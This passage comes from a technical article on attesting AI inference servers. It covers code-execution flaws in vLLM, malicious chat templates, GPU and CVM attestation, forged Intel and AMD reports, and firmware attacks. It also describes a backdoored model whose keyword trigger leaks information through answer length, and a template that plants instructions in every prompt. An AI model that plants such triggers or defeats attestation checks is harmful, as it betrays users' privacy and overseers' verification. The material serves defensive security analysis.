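In vLLM before version 0.11.1, leaving the option off did not always prevent the download. One of its classes for reading model settings followed a reference in the configuration file, downloaded the Python code it pointed to and ran it, even when the operator had explicitly refused remote code (CVE-2025-66448). The reference could point to a different repository, so a verifier could have had correct hashes for every file in the model's folder, including the configuration file, and still have known nothing about the code that ran.

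Templates can also run code, though this is less obvious. A chat model receives a conversation as a single text, with markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The server assembles this text using a template file, which usually comes with the model. Many templates use Jinja, a small language with loops, conditions and access to Python objects. If the server evaluates a template without restrictions, the template can call functions unrelated to its task. The library llama-cpp-python evaluated templates this way until 2024, so a model file with a malicious template could run code on the server (CVE-2024-34359).

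Servers now commonly evaluate templates in a sandbox that blocks such access. But a sandboxed template still controls every prompt the model receives. It could add an instruction to each conversation, such as one to recommend a certain product, without any change to the weights. Anyone attesting to a model should therefore hash the template, configuration and tokenizer file along with the weights.

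### Flaws in an approved server

A model server can also run foreign code without a malicious file, because it accepts network requests, some of which contain complex data. Two flaws in vLLM show how this happens.

In vLLM versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, an optional feature for dividing work among several servers exchanged pickle data over unauthenticated network connections, so anyone who could reach those connections could run code on the server (CVE-2025-32444). A second flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 until 0.11.1. Users could send a prompt as an array of numbers instead of text, which vLLM opened with torch.load, and a crafted array could corrupt the server's memory and possibly run code (CVE-2025-62164). Storing the model's weights in safetensors would not have prevented this, because the pickle data arrived with the user's request.

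In both cases the attack happens after launch, so it does not change the launch digest. Measurement still helps, because the verifier can refuse a server that runs a vulnerable version. To do so, it must know which version of vLLM is in the image that each launch digest corresponds to, so the publisher needs to keep a list of the components in each image. Meta now produces such lists for its open-source dependencies.

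Users send requests of this kind, and in a shared service the victims may be other users. Meta acknowledges in its threat model that each CVM serves several people and that a compromise of any program in it puts other users' messages at risk. Meta has removed unneeded dependencies from vLLM and runs it in a container, which limits where stolen data can go. But vLLM has to process the messages inside that container, so the container cannot keep them from an attacker who controls vLLM.

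The audit offers limited reassurance about the server itself. Hess and colleagues say they did not comprehensively analyse the earlier open-source model software. Meta moved to vLLM before the fix reviews, which covered all 28 issues in five engineer-days.

### What Linux records about scripts

The division between data and instructions is also a problem for ordinary scripts, including the Python files that make up most of a model server. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can measure files after boot. It adds each measured file's hash to a log and extends a TPM register, so a verifier can check the log as it would a boot log. A CVM on SEV-SNP needs a virtual TPM for this.

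IMA measures only what its policy specifies, and it measures nothing if the administrator chooses no policy. The standard policy, described in the IMA documentation's *IMA Policy*, covers programs the kernel executes, libraries a program loads for execution, kernel modules, firmware, and any file that root, the administrator account, opens for reading. IMA's record of a script therefore depends on how the script starts.

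| How the code reaches the interpreter | What the standard policy records |
|---|---|
| The kernel starts the script directly | The script and the interpreter |
| The interpreter opens the script, running as root | The interpreter, and the script as a file that root read |
| The interpreter opens the script, running under an ordinary account | The interpreter only |
| The interpreter receives the code on its command line | The interpreter only |

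Model servers often run under an ordinary account, which is good practice for other reasons. In that case the log contains the hashes of the Python interpreter and compiled libraries, but not those of the Python files that contain most of the server's logic or of a pickle file that holds the weights. The policy also skips some file systems entirely, including tmpfs, which keeps files in memory.

An administrator could write a policy that measures every file, but IMA's documentation advises against it. Each log entry can take 300 bytes, and even with a sensible policy a log may grow to 100,000 entries, or about 30 megabytes. Frequently changing files have no reference value, so a verifier learns nothing from their hashes.

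### Asking the kernel before running a script

Linux 6.14 added a way for interpreters to close this gap. Before running a script, an interpreter can pass the AT_EXECVE_CHECK flag to the kernel function that starts programs. The kernel then runs its usual checks on the file and reports whether it would allow the file to run, without running it. A change described by Zohar (2024), in *[PATCH v23 8/8] ima* also lets IMA measure the file at this point and compare the measurement with an approved value. If they don't match, the kernel returns an error, but the interpreter can still run the script.

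Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* sets out what interpreters should do:

- They should make the call for every file that contains code from the interpreter's point of view, and check the file they have already opened instead of looking it up again by name, since someone could replace it in between.
- If a setting called SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE is on, they should refuse any file that fails the check.
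- If SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE is on, they should refuse code typed by a user or passed on the command line. Code that arrives through an open file may still run if the file passes the check.

Both settings are off by default, in which case the interpreter should still make the call but ignore the result. The call is still useful for attestation because IMA can record the script's hash. A complete record may be enough for a remote verifier, but an operator who wants to keep unapproved scripts from running needs enforcement.

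The record is complete only if the interpreter makes the call every time. An interpreter that never makes the call leaves the same log as one that ran no scripts, so the verifier has to know from the interpreter's hash whether it makes the call. Compiled libraries need checking too. The documentation mentions LD_PRELOAD, the variable behind the settings-file attack on WhatsApp's CVMs, as an easy way around a system that checks only scripts.

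Few interpreters appear to have adopted the facility. The undated forum thread *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture) and Linux executability secure bits* proposes it for Python. The proposer had found only an open request for Perl and no progress elsewhere. A respondent explains that the standard version of Python is unlikely to include it for now, because users would expect complete protection and the project doesn't have the staff to promise that. The respondent suggests building a custom Python with audit hooks, which are functions that Python calls before sensitive operations. Python calls these hooks when it looks up a function named in a pickle file, so a custom build could cover pickle files as well as scripts.

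Compatibility is another obstacle, because the kernel approves a file only if its permissions mark it as executable. Berger (2024), in *[PATCH v2] ima*, observes that scripts passed to a shell or to Python have never needed that mark, so an interpreter that enforced the check would reject many scripts that work today.

A script can also change between the check and the moment the interpreter reads it. Salaün (2025), in *[RFC PATCH v1 0/2] Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, proposed a flag that would block writing to a script while an interpreter uses it. Christian Brauner, who maintains that part of the kernel, rejected the idea and said the work belonged in the interpreters. In the same discussion, Roberto Sassu, an IMA developer, explained that IMA normally logs when one program writes to a file that another is reading. It skips this test for files about to be executed, on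 the assumption that the kernel blocks such writes, but the kernel does not block them for scripts that go through the new check. Someone who already has the script open for writing could therefore alter it after IMA has measured the genuine version, and "the remote attestation will succeed". Sassu proposed extending the test to these files, which would leave a warning in the log.

For an AI service in a CVM, a read-only file system is usually simpler. If a measured kernel checks the whole file system against a known hash, that hash covers every Python file on it, whether or not the file is considered code, and nobody can change a script after the check. The new facility is then needed only for scripts from outside that file system, and a careful operator would have none.

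### Three claims about a model

A company that says it attests to its model may mean that the weights are the approved ones, that loading them runs no foreign code, or that the model behaves well, and each claim needs different evidence.

A service can attest to its model weights if measured software hashes them, along with their names, and either reports the hash or rejects weights whose hash is wrong. The approval of those weights may be fairly old. Meta lets the log proofs for its models stay valid for months, and those for CVM images for weeks, because it updates models less regularly.

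The second claim, about the loader, is that the server accepts only a file format that contains no executable instructions, downloads no code and evaluates templates in a sandbox. A verifier can confirm this if the measured image fixes all three behaviors. Confidence then depends on the quality of the code that reads the files, and even a well-regarded loader can have a serious flaw, as PyTorch's restricted mode did.

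No hash can establish the third. But if an independent laboratory has tested a model, a user can learn from a matching hash that the same weights are running now. The laboratory's results apply only if the prompts, template and settings also match, and testing can still miss behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger.

Finding TOB-WAPI-16 describes such a model. An insider could train it to give much longer answers whenever a conversation contains certain keywords, by adding characters invisible on the screen. Encryption hides an answer's content but not its length, so someone watching the network could tell which conversations mentioned the keywords. The attack would work even if the weights were in safetensors, with a correct hash and a valid log proof, and it would run no foreign code. Meta considers the impact low because the attack is sophisticated and reveals little about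 users the attacker cannot identify. Meta had not fixed the issue when the review ended. Hess and colleagues recommended padding all answers so that many have the same length. The server program would add this padding, so a verifier could confirm it from the measured code, which is not possible for the model's behaviour.

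## Virtual machines that vouch for GPUs and other servers

A CVM that loads approved weights with a safe loader still sends them to a GPU, which the CPU's attestation report doesn't cover. The GPU has to supply its own evidence, and software in the CVM usually collects and checks it, so the client's trust in the GPU depends on its trust in the CVM. The client needs similar trust in the service when the service forwards requests to other servers or has an outside company check reports.

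### Two reports, one result

Composite attestation combines evidence from several devices or programs into a single result. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, trace the process for NVIDIA's H100 GPU:

1. The processor attests to the CVM.
2. The GPU driver, the program in the CVM that controls the GPU, negotiates secret keys with the GPU.
3. A verifier program in the CVM collects the GPU's certificates, follows them to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them.
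4. The verifier requests a signed report from the GPU and compares the measurements in it with reference values that NVIDIA has signed.
5. If everything matches, the CVM can put the GPU into its ready state, and the GPU starts accepting work.

The client then sees the processor's evidence about the CVM together with the result of the GPU check.

The keys from step 2 protect the later traffic. The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, and the host can watch the connection between the two, so the CVM encrypts its data and places it in a shared buffer. The GPU then decrypts the data into a protected region of its own memory. NVIDIA leaves that memory unencrypted, relying on a hardware firewall to keep the host out and on the memory being in the same sealed package as the GPU's cores.

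The GPU's own startup relies on signatures. Its firmware loads in stages, and each stage accepts code that NVIDIA has signed, including old code with known flaws. But a verifier can see from the GPU's attestation report which firmware it loaded, and reject an outdated version.

### What the GPU report measures

The GPU's report contains 64 measurement records and a block of data identifying the driver and firmware versions. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS tested an H100 attached to a TDX virtual machine on Google Cloud and reported that the measurements cover the firmware stored on the card, the fuses NVIDIA sets during manufacture, and the firmware the driver loads at startup.

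Intel (2026) publishes a sample result from Trust Authority, its verification service. For each GPU, the result lists the hardware model, firmware and driver versions, nonce, certificate status, and whether debugging is off. It has no field for the programs that run on the GPU or for model weights.

NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists GPU claims and measurements of the CVM's image as evidence for the verifier, but puts the model's digest under a separate step, in which the CVM fetches the model from storage. A vendor's claim that GPU attestation covers the model can be true only if it refers to a wider scheme in which measured software in the CVM checks the weights.

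The GPU is like the loader that records nothing. It runs whatever program the CVM sends through the encrypted channel, and its report is the same whichever program it runs. Encryption stops the host from altering the program in transit, but the client has to rely on the CVM's evidence to learn which program the CVM sent.

The driver's integrity is easier to misjudge because its version number appears in the result. CENSUS points out that the GPU's report establishes the integrity of the firmware that the driver loaded, but not of the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the key negotiation and undermine the encrypted channel.

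| Component | Evidence about it |
|---|---|
| GPU firmware, fuses and security settings | The GPU's report |
| GPU driver | The CVM's evidence, if a measured component checks the driver's file |
| Programs that run on the GPU | The CVM's evidence, on the same condition |
| Model weights | A hash that measured software in the CVM checks or reports |

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes protecting weights by releasing the decryption key only to a CVM whose attestation evidence passes verification. This protects the owner against theft, but a user can't tell from it which model is answering unless the CVM's image also blocks every other model.

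### Testing the barrier between host and GPU

Outsiders can examine only part of this system, because the kernel driver is its only open-source component. Gu and colleagues modified that driver to record its exchanges with an H100 and tested what a hostile host could see.

Gu and colleagues first read the whole 16-megabyte address range through which a host controls the GPU, four bytes at a time, for a total of about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did (1,042 locations). NVIDIA doesn't publish the purpose of those locations, and they ask the company to explain why the host needs them.

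The messages between the driver and the GPU's management processor leaked more. Their contents are encrypted, but their headers and the table of their memory locations are not. A host can find the table, see which messages are active, and sometimes infer what kind of command the driver has sent. Timing also reveals a little, since in 4,394 recorded transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than small ones. Gu and colleagues reported all this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers and making the timing uniform.

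These leaks reveal activity, and none of the experiments recovered a prompt or a weight. That is reassuring for the parts Gu and colleagues could observe. But an AI model's programs and data pass through CUDA, NVIDIA's closed software for running programs on GPUs, and the researchers could intercept only CUDA's calls to other components. They label their account of how CUDA protects the programs it launches as speculation.

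### Tying the GPU to the CVM

A client that receives two valid reports still has to know that they belong together. Let D be the CVM's launch digest, n the client's nonce and K the public key of the client's connection. The processor signs

(D, H(n ‖ K)),

and the GPU signs

(M, m),

where M stands for its measurements and m for a nonce. Neither statement mentions the other device. A matching nonce shows that the GPU's report is fresh, but a dishonest server could pass m to a GPU in another building and return its report.

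The GPU's physical location matters less than who holds the keys. If the CVM's encrypted channel ends in a genuine GPU in confidential mode, the host cannot read the data, wherever that GPU is. The client needs to know that the GPU that signed the report is the one at the other end of the channel, and only the CVM can check this. The client therefore relies on measured software to link the report to the channel, namely the driver that negotiates the keys and the verifier that collects the report.

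The host may also try to swap the GPU after the check. The host controls which GPU is attached to which CVM, and NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe servers that run several CVMs with one GPU each. According to Gu and colleagues, during a reset a GPU erases its keys and wipes its memory before the host can see that memory. A substitute GPU would not have the keys and could not decrypt the CVM's data.

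CENSUS built a complete version of this chain. Its server created a key and certificate, and the processor's report included a hash of the certificate. The client checked that report first, then requested the GPU's result over a connection secured by the same certificate. This let the client verify that the result came from the attested CVM. But the server chose the nonce for the GPU's report, so the client also relied on the CVM for the report's freshness.

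A server could instead include a hash of the GPU's report, R, in the data that the processor signs:

(D, H(n ‖ K ‖ R)).

This prevents anyone from replacing R later, but it still shows only that software with launch digest D supplied R, much as the attestation agent in WhatsApp's service supplies its list of loaded files.

A CVM with several GPUs also has to report on all of them. Intel's service accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in one request and returns a result for each, plus an overall verdict. The verdict covers only the GPUs in the request, so it could still be positive if the software that collects the evidence left one out. A careful client therefore compares the number of results with the number of GPUs it expects.

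### What forged processor evidence does to the GPU's report

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2025, describes an attack that targets the memory encryption CVMs depend on. On current Intel and AMD servers this encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Someone who can watch the traffic between processor and memory can recognise repeated values and, in some cases, work out a secret. The researchers built the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

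The attack affected a part of TDX that clients never deal with directly. Before a TDX virtual machine's report can leave the server, an Intel program outside the virtual machine must sign it. A second Intel program certifies the first one's signing key. The researchers extracted the second program's certification key from a fully updated server with Intel's highest trust rating. They could then sign any TDX report on a computer without TDX.

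Six months earlier, CENSUS had said that only Intel could access the private half of this key. It had also rebuilt the first signing program from its source code and obtained the expected hash. Such a check confirms what the program is, but it cannot stop someone who watches the memory from learning the program's secrets.

The researchers then used dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX virtual machines, and presented an NVIDIA GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no hardware protection.

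In the notation above, the attacker signs a false statement containing the approved D and the attacker's own key K, and presents it with a genuine GPU report from elsewhere. Both pass the client's checks, so the client encrypts its prompt with K, and the attacker reads it on an ordinary machine. The attack did not require breaking the GPU or forging its report, because the evidence that should have tied the GPU to a protected CVM was part of what the attacker forged.

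The results for AMD were narrower. On AMD's newest server processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from encryption software running inside a CVM. Those keys belong to the customer's software, not AMD, so this experiment did not forge an AMD report. Separately, however, flaws in AMD's firmware have exposed AMD's own signing keys.

Intel wrote in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. It also told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. AMD also considered these attacks out of scope and planned no firmware updates, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. NVIDIA's trust model also excludes physical attacks.

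The manufacturers assume that a trustworthy data centre guards the server, but many customers use attestation because they don't want to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues attribute the problem to this mismatch. They say clients can address it by demanding proof that a server is in a secure cloud facility, or by accepting only particular processors known to be in one. Either remedy would stop someone who has extracted a key from a processor at home, but not an attacker who runs the approved facility.

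### An attested router in front of ordinary servers

The CVM in a GPU service at least checks the device it sends data to. Some attested programs forward data to servers that have produced no evidence. One example is AEGIS, an attested router that Xie and colleagues built to sit between users and AI companies.

They were concerned with the router's operator. A dishonest operator can copy passwords from a request or change the answer. For instance, it can replace the name of a software package in an installation command, which a coding assistant may then run on the user's computer. It can restrict these changes to requests that contain a certain keyword, so that test requests don't expose them.

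AEGIS puts the code that handles the text in an enclave, an area of memory closed to the host, and leaves accounts and billing outside. The code copies each request and answer without changing a byte. The host still chooses which provider will serve a request, but it can only pick a name from a list in the measured image. With three entries on the list, its choice conveys at most

log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits

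per request, and every option is a destination that the client could inspect in advance. In tests, all four kinds of attack succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS.

The evidence covers only the router. The providers are ordinary web servers, which Xie and colleagues assume are honest. The enclave checks a provider's certificate as a browser would, which shows that it has reached the right company's address but reveals nothing about the provider's model, software or logging. A compromised certificate authority could also defeat this check by issuing a false certificate, because AEGIS accepts certificates from any recognised authority.

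A user who reads that a service is attested could easily miss this, because the operator's claim is true of the router and the router's report has the same form as a model server's. To tell them apart, a client has to know from the measured code what the program does with the text and where it sends it.

AEGIS does so little that people can realistically review its code. The part that handles plain text has 851 lines. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the nearest open alternative has 10,434. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in the code and asked two AI coding assistants to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. The researchers present this as a pilot, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. The router added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, of which 3.7 would be needed even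 without the enclave.

The remedy for unattested providers is to repeat the check at each step. If the next server can attest, the router can require a report with an approved measurement before forwarding anything, as WhatsApp's orchestrator does with its model servers. Xie and colleagues describe this as future work for AEGIS. It would require the AI companies' cooperation, which the current design deliberately avoids needing.

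The host can still see the size and timing of the encrypted messages. Language models send answers in small pieces, and earlier research has reconstructed text from the lengths of those pieces. The router's operator is well placed to try this because all the traffic passes through its machines. The enclave could pad the messages to hide their lengths, but AEGIS doesn't yet do this.

### Verdicts from outside services

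Checking attestation reports takes effort because the client needs certificates, lists of revoked keys, current reference values and code that can parse each manufacturer's format. Companies therefore offer to check reports as a service and send the client a signed verdict.

Intel Trust Authority is one such service. For a CVM with a GPU, it checks the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. NVIDIA compares that evidence with its reference values and signs a verdict. Intel verifies the signature and includes NVIDIA's verdict in its own signed verdict. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no result.

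For GPUs, one company, NVIDIA, therefore makes the hardware, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and judges the evidence. A client that uses an NVIDIA GPU already has to trust NVIDIA for the first three. NVIDIA's judging service adds the risk that an insider or intruder could sign a favourable verdict on evidence that should fail. Trust Authority can also check the GPU's evidence itself with a locally deployed verifier, which removes the call to that service, but the verifier still gets its reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA.

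CENSUS calls the verification service an additional trust anchor. In its tests, it also checked Intel's evidence directly, using certificates from Intel's public servers. This takes more work but keeps the service out of the trusted computing base. A client that uses the service still has to check the signature on the verdict, confirm the nonce, and compare the measurements copied into the verdict with its own reference values. The client should also know whose policy the service applied, because "success" means only that the evidence satisfied that policy.

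The verifier's own code can also have flaws. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) counts eleven built-in modules for different platforms in Trustee, an open-source verifier. These modules read data that an attacker may have written, and they use large libraries with a history of serious flaws. A flaw in one module can compromise the verifier's results for every platform.

In their alternative, the machine being checked sends its evidence along with a program to check it, or a reference to that program. The verifier hashes the program, runs it in a sandbox, and includes the hash in its signed result. The client can then see which program checked the evidence and decide whether to accept it. A bad program cannot access the verifier's signing key or affect the results for other platforms.

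A machine can safely supply the program that checks it only if the policy lists the acceptable checking programs and does not depend on anything those programs report. Otherwise a malicious program could falsely indicate that it had checked a genuine TDX report and be judged by the rules for TDX.

The policy can list programs by exact hash or by signer, with the same consequences as for boot loaders. If it names only a signer, the signature needs an expiry date and the signer needs a way to revoke it.

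Sadri Sinaki and colleagues say that TrustMee cannot detect errors in an approved checking program or false statements from a compromised trusted supplier, and that these failures affect attestation systems in general. The first version of WhatsApp's app had a faulty checking program, which did not compare the firmware versions in a report with those in AMD's certificate. The faulty code would still have matched its exact hash every time. TrustMee would show afterwards which program was at fault and would confine the damage to one platform.

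### The cost of attesting the application

A CVM's launch digest usually leaves out the application, and the GPU's report doesn't include it either. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap and measures the overhead. The insider it considers is an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many clouds use to manage containers. Such an administrator can open a command line with full rights inside a running CVM.

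In this system, a measured module in the CVM's kernel signs a hash of the application when it starts. A separate service, which also runs in protected memory, compares the hash with the user's policy and releases decryption keys only to the approved application. An administrator who opens a command line in the CVM therefore doesn't receive the keys.

Attesting the CVM and an NVIDIA H200 GPU took 1.1611 seconds on average over 100 runs. The application added 0.0147 seconds, or

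0.0147 / 1.1611 ≈ 1.27%.

Adding application attestation to the CVM did not measurably slow an eight-billion-parameter Llama model once it was running. But confidential computing itself had a throughput overhead of 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for batches of 64, compared with an ordinary virtual machine and GPU. This overhead comes mainly from encrypting and copying data between the CVM and GPU, so it shrinks when the GPU does more computing for each transfer.

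The 1.27% is best read as a lower bound for a real service. The test application did nothing except exit, all checks ran on one machine without network delays, and the researchers installed the module's signing key by hand instead of fetching it after attestation. The average of 0.0147 seconds had a standard deviation of 0.1508 seconds, about ten times as large, so a few runs must have taken much longer. Even if the added time were ten times larger, it would still be small compared with the time needed to attest the CVM and GPU.

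The checks were incomplete. The server was a pre-production model that Intel's verification library didn't recognise, so the researchers skipped one check of the processor's report. Their version of Trustee did not fully support the H200, so they also skipped the GPU measurements it didn't recognise. These omissions are acceptable in a speed test, but in a live service they would mean that an approved verifier was accepting evidence it had not fully examined.

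For speed, the system does not encrypt the application's memory separately from the rest of the CVM. It relies on the CVM's kernel to keep the administrator from reading that memory, and the researchers disabled the kernel's functions for copying memory out. The client can verify from the CVM's measurements that this kernel is running, but a flaw in it would expose the application and its keys.

### What NVIDIA excludes

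NVIDIA's trust model claims protection against an administrator who reads a CVM's memory from the host, and against anyone who copies unencrypted weights from a disk or attaches ordinary debugging tools to the protected program. It then names what confidential computing does not protect against:

- a malicious CVM image from the model's provider
- vulnerable model-serving code inside the CVM
- an application that logs its users' requests
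- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
- side channels, such as the timing of messages
- physical attacks

The first three concern software that may match its reference value exactly. NVIDIA writes that the parties don't normally need to read all of each other's source code, because they can agree on signed files, measured builds, network paths and logging rules. It says demanding deployments may still need a source review, an outside audit or a reproducible build for code that handles customers' data.

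NVIDIA also leaves availability to the operator, who can switch the machine off, block its network connection or refuse to start the CVM.

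## Processor firmware that signs the attestation report

On an AMD server, the security processor's firmware measures the CVM, then writes and signs the attestation report. Because this trusted intermediary produces the evidence itself, a flaw in the firmware, or in the hardware it relies on, can make a correctly signed report false. The report can also be true but useless if the CPU cores no longer enforce the protection it describes. Google's researchers found a flaw of this second kind, EntrySign, in 2024.

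### A signature check with a published key

Microcode is code inside a processor that determines how its cores carry out instructions. AMD fixes errors in it with signed patches, which the host loads. The cores check each access to a CVM's memory, so anyone who can load their own microcode can undermine those checks.

A digital signature covers a hash of a file, so it is equally valid for any other file with the same hash. This is normally safe because nobody can find a second file that matches. However, *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that AMD's patch loader computed the hash with CMAC, a message authentication code. Two parties who share a secret key use such a code to detect changes made to their messages by anyone without the key. It was not designed to stop someone who has the key from creating a second message with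 the same code.

CMAC works through a message block by block and keeps a running value c. Apart from a small adjustment to the last block, the rule is

cᵢ = E(cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the next block, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and E encrypts the result with the key. Someone who knows the key can change an early block, compute how the running value differs, and choose a later block that cancels the difference. The final value is then the same as before, and AMD's signature on the original patch also fits the altered one.

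Every processor needs the key to check patches, so one leaked copy endangers all chips that share it. Google's researchers recognised that the key in an old processor from Zen 1, the first generation of AMD's Zen designs, was a published example from a US government standard. AMD had kept using it until at least Zen 4. The loader used CMAC both to recognise AMD's public key and to check the patch's contents, and the researchers defeated both checks.

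The attack requires administrator rights on the host, which a cloud operator has. According to AMD, it could compromise a CVM's confidentiality and integrity. The launch digest would still be correct, because the CVM's contents would not have changed.

AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. The security processor, which starts before the main cores, now installs the new check before they can load any patch. AMD also raised the version number of the SEV firmware, the part of the security processor's software that manages CVMs, so that attestation reports show whether the fix is in place. Verifiers need to check this number, because a verifier that compared only launch digests would accept a vulnerable server. The number must be at least 24 on Milan (EPYC 7003) and 23 on Genoa (EPYC 9004).

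Google reported the flaw, CVE-2024-56161, on 25 September 2024. AMD sent customers a fix under embargo in December and announced the flaw on 3 February 2025. In April, AMD added Zen 5 to its list of affected generations, which had covered Zen 1 to Zen 4.

### A different key for each firmware version

Requiring a minimum firmware version protects a client only if an attacker cannot use old firmware to forge a report with a newer version number. AMD's earlier designs for encrypted virtual machines did not prevent this because each chip had one permanent signing key. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and sign reports with any version number.

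SEV-SNP, which first appeared on Milan, replaced this key with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which depends on both the chip and its firmware versions. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains how the chip derives the VCEK. Fuses set during manufacture hold a secret root seed. When the chip starts, permanent boot code reads the seed, hashes it repeatedly, passes only the result to the next piece of firmware, and blocks further reading of the fuses until the power goes off. The newer that firmware is, the fewer times the boot code hashes the seed.

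Versions run from 0 to 255. Let s₂₅₅ be the value at the start of the chain and let

sᵥ = H(sᵥ₊₁),

so that sᵥ is s₂₅₅ hashed 255 − v times. The chip gives firmware of version v a value computed from sᵥ.

Versions 24 and 29 are the minimum SEV firmware versions for two fixes on Milan. The chip reaches s₂₉ after 226 hashes and s₂₄ after 231. Firmware with s₂₉ can hash it five more times to obtain s₂₄. AMD allows this deliberately so that new firmware can still sign with an older version's key. But firmware with s₂₄ would have to reverse five hashes to obtain s₂₉, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse even one. An attacker who takes over version 24 can therefore write "29" in a report but cannot sign it with the key for version 29.

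A verifier has to check the firmware versions in AMD's certificate for the key that signs the report, as well as the versions in the report itself. WhatsApp's app did not check both at first.

Milan has three such chains, for the security processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode. Each chain starts from the value that the previous one produced. Someone who controls an old bootloader can therefore compute keys for every version of the SEV firmware, but only in combination with that bootloader's version number. A verifier needs to set a minimum version for each component, because if it checks only the SEV firmware's version, someone with an old bootloader can still deceive it.

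The scheme depends on keeping the root seed secret, because anyone who has it can derive every later value, including those for firmware versions AMD has not yet released.

### Two flaws that exposed the root seed

Shen and Qin extracted this seed from Milan processors using software alone, by combining two attacks they call MilanLaunchy and BadFuse. They tested the EPYC 7413.

MilanLaunchy lets an attacker run their own code on the security processor. Some early Milan firmware was encrypted, and AMD's signature covered the encrypted file. The chip checked the signature and then decrypted the file, but it did not check the decrypted code. An attacker who interfered with the decryption could therefore change the code that ran without changing the signed file. CIRCL's public record of the flaw, *cve-2021-26315* (2021), describes it in one sentence, and Shen and Qin were the first to turn it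 into a working attack.

In response, AMD had stopped distributing encrypted firmware in 2021 and raised the bootloader's version number. It could not change the permanent boot code, and Milan cannot refuse an old bootloader, so an attacker can always reinstall a vulnerable one. But the chip then derives only the values for the lowest version. Shen and Qin agree that this fix worked as long as the root seed stayed secret.

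BadFuse removes that condition. The boot code stops later programs from reading the fuses that hold the seed, but nothing stops them from writing to those fuses or to nearby ones that control which firmware the chip trusts. BadFuse shows two independent ways to exploit this write access. One makes the chip accept the attacker's own firmware, labelled version 255, which receives a value as useful as the root seed. The other deduces the seed from the effects of the writes.

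Other researchers had obtained the same seed in 2021 by disturbing a processor's voltage, a physical attack that generally requires opening the server. The new attack requires only control of the host and the ability to replace the motherboard's firmware, and on many servers an administrator can replace that firmware remotely. AMD's design is supposed to withstand an adversary with this level of access.

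### AMD's response

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy on 6 January 2026. AMD first set an embargo until 24 February, then extended it to 12 May because the flaw also affects a line of workstation processors. The researchers reported BadFuse on 8 April. AMD replied on 29 April that no action was necessary, because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy and MilanLaunchy exploits a flaw that was already public.

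AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published when the embargo ended, describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on modern firmware. It doesn't mention BadFuse.

The statement about modern firmware is accurate, but the host's operator chooses which firmware to install. AMD is also right that BadFuse needs another flaw first. However, the 2021 fix left old firmware exploitable and relied on the root seed to limit the damage. BadFuse defeats that fix, so its dependence on an older flaw is a weak reason not to address it.

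Checking the versions in AMD's certificate doesn't prevent this attack. An attacker who has the chip's root seed can compute its key for whichever versions the verifier requires, and AMD's key service supplies a genuine certificate for that chip and those versions. The attacker can then use a computer with no hardware protection to sign a report that contains the approved launch digest and the attacker's own connection key. The report's versions match the certificate's, the signature is valid, and the certificate leads back to AMD's root key.

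Some newer fixes are less firmly tied to the key than the version numbers are. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (11 August 2026) concerns another way to run code on the security processor, which Shen also reported and which requires physical access. The attestation report indicates the fix with a single platform-state bit, and AMD did not raise the bootloader's version number on Milan. Fixed and vulnerable bootloaders with the same version number receive the same secret value. An attacker who controlled the vulnerable bootloader could probably set the bit, and the certificate would not show that the fix was missing.

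### Fabricked: a genuine signature on a false digest

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, USENIX Security 2026) shows how the motherboard's boot firmware can prevent the security processor's safeguards from taking effect. The attacker never learns a signing key or runs code on the security processor.

SEV-SNP keeps a Reverse Map Table in main memory that records each page's owner and what that owner may do with the page. The security processor fills in this table when the host turns SEV-SNP on. These writes travel through AMD's Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the processor to memory and devices. The boot firmware sets some of the routes in this network because it has information about the motherboard's devices. It is then supposed to have the settings locked.

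AMD treats the boot firmware as untrusted, but the security processor did not verify that the settings were locked. A malicious host could leave them unlocked and redirect the security processor's writes so that they never reached the table. Startup still finished without an error, and the table stayed as the host had prepared it. The host could then alter memory it should not have been able to access, including the page where the security processor stores a CVM's launch digest.

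The researchers ran two tests on an EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor. In the first, they started an approved image, saved its launch digest, then started a modified image and replaced its digest with the saved one. Every time, the security processor signed a report that described the approved image.

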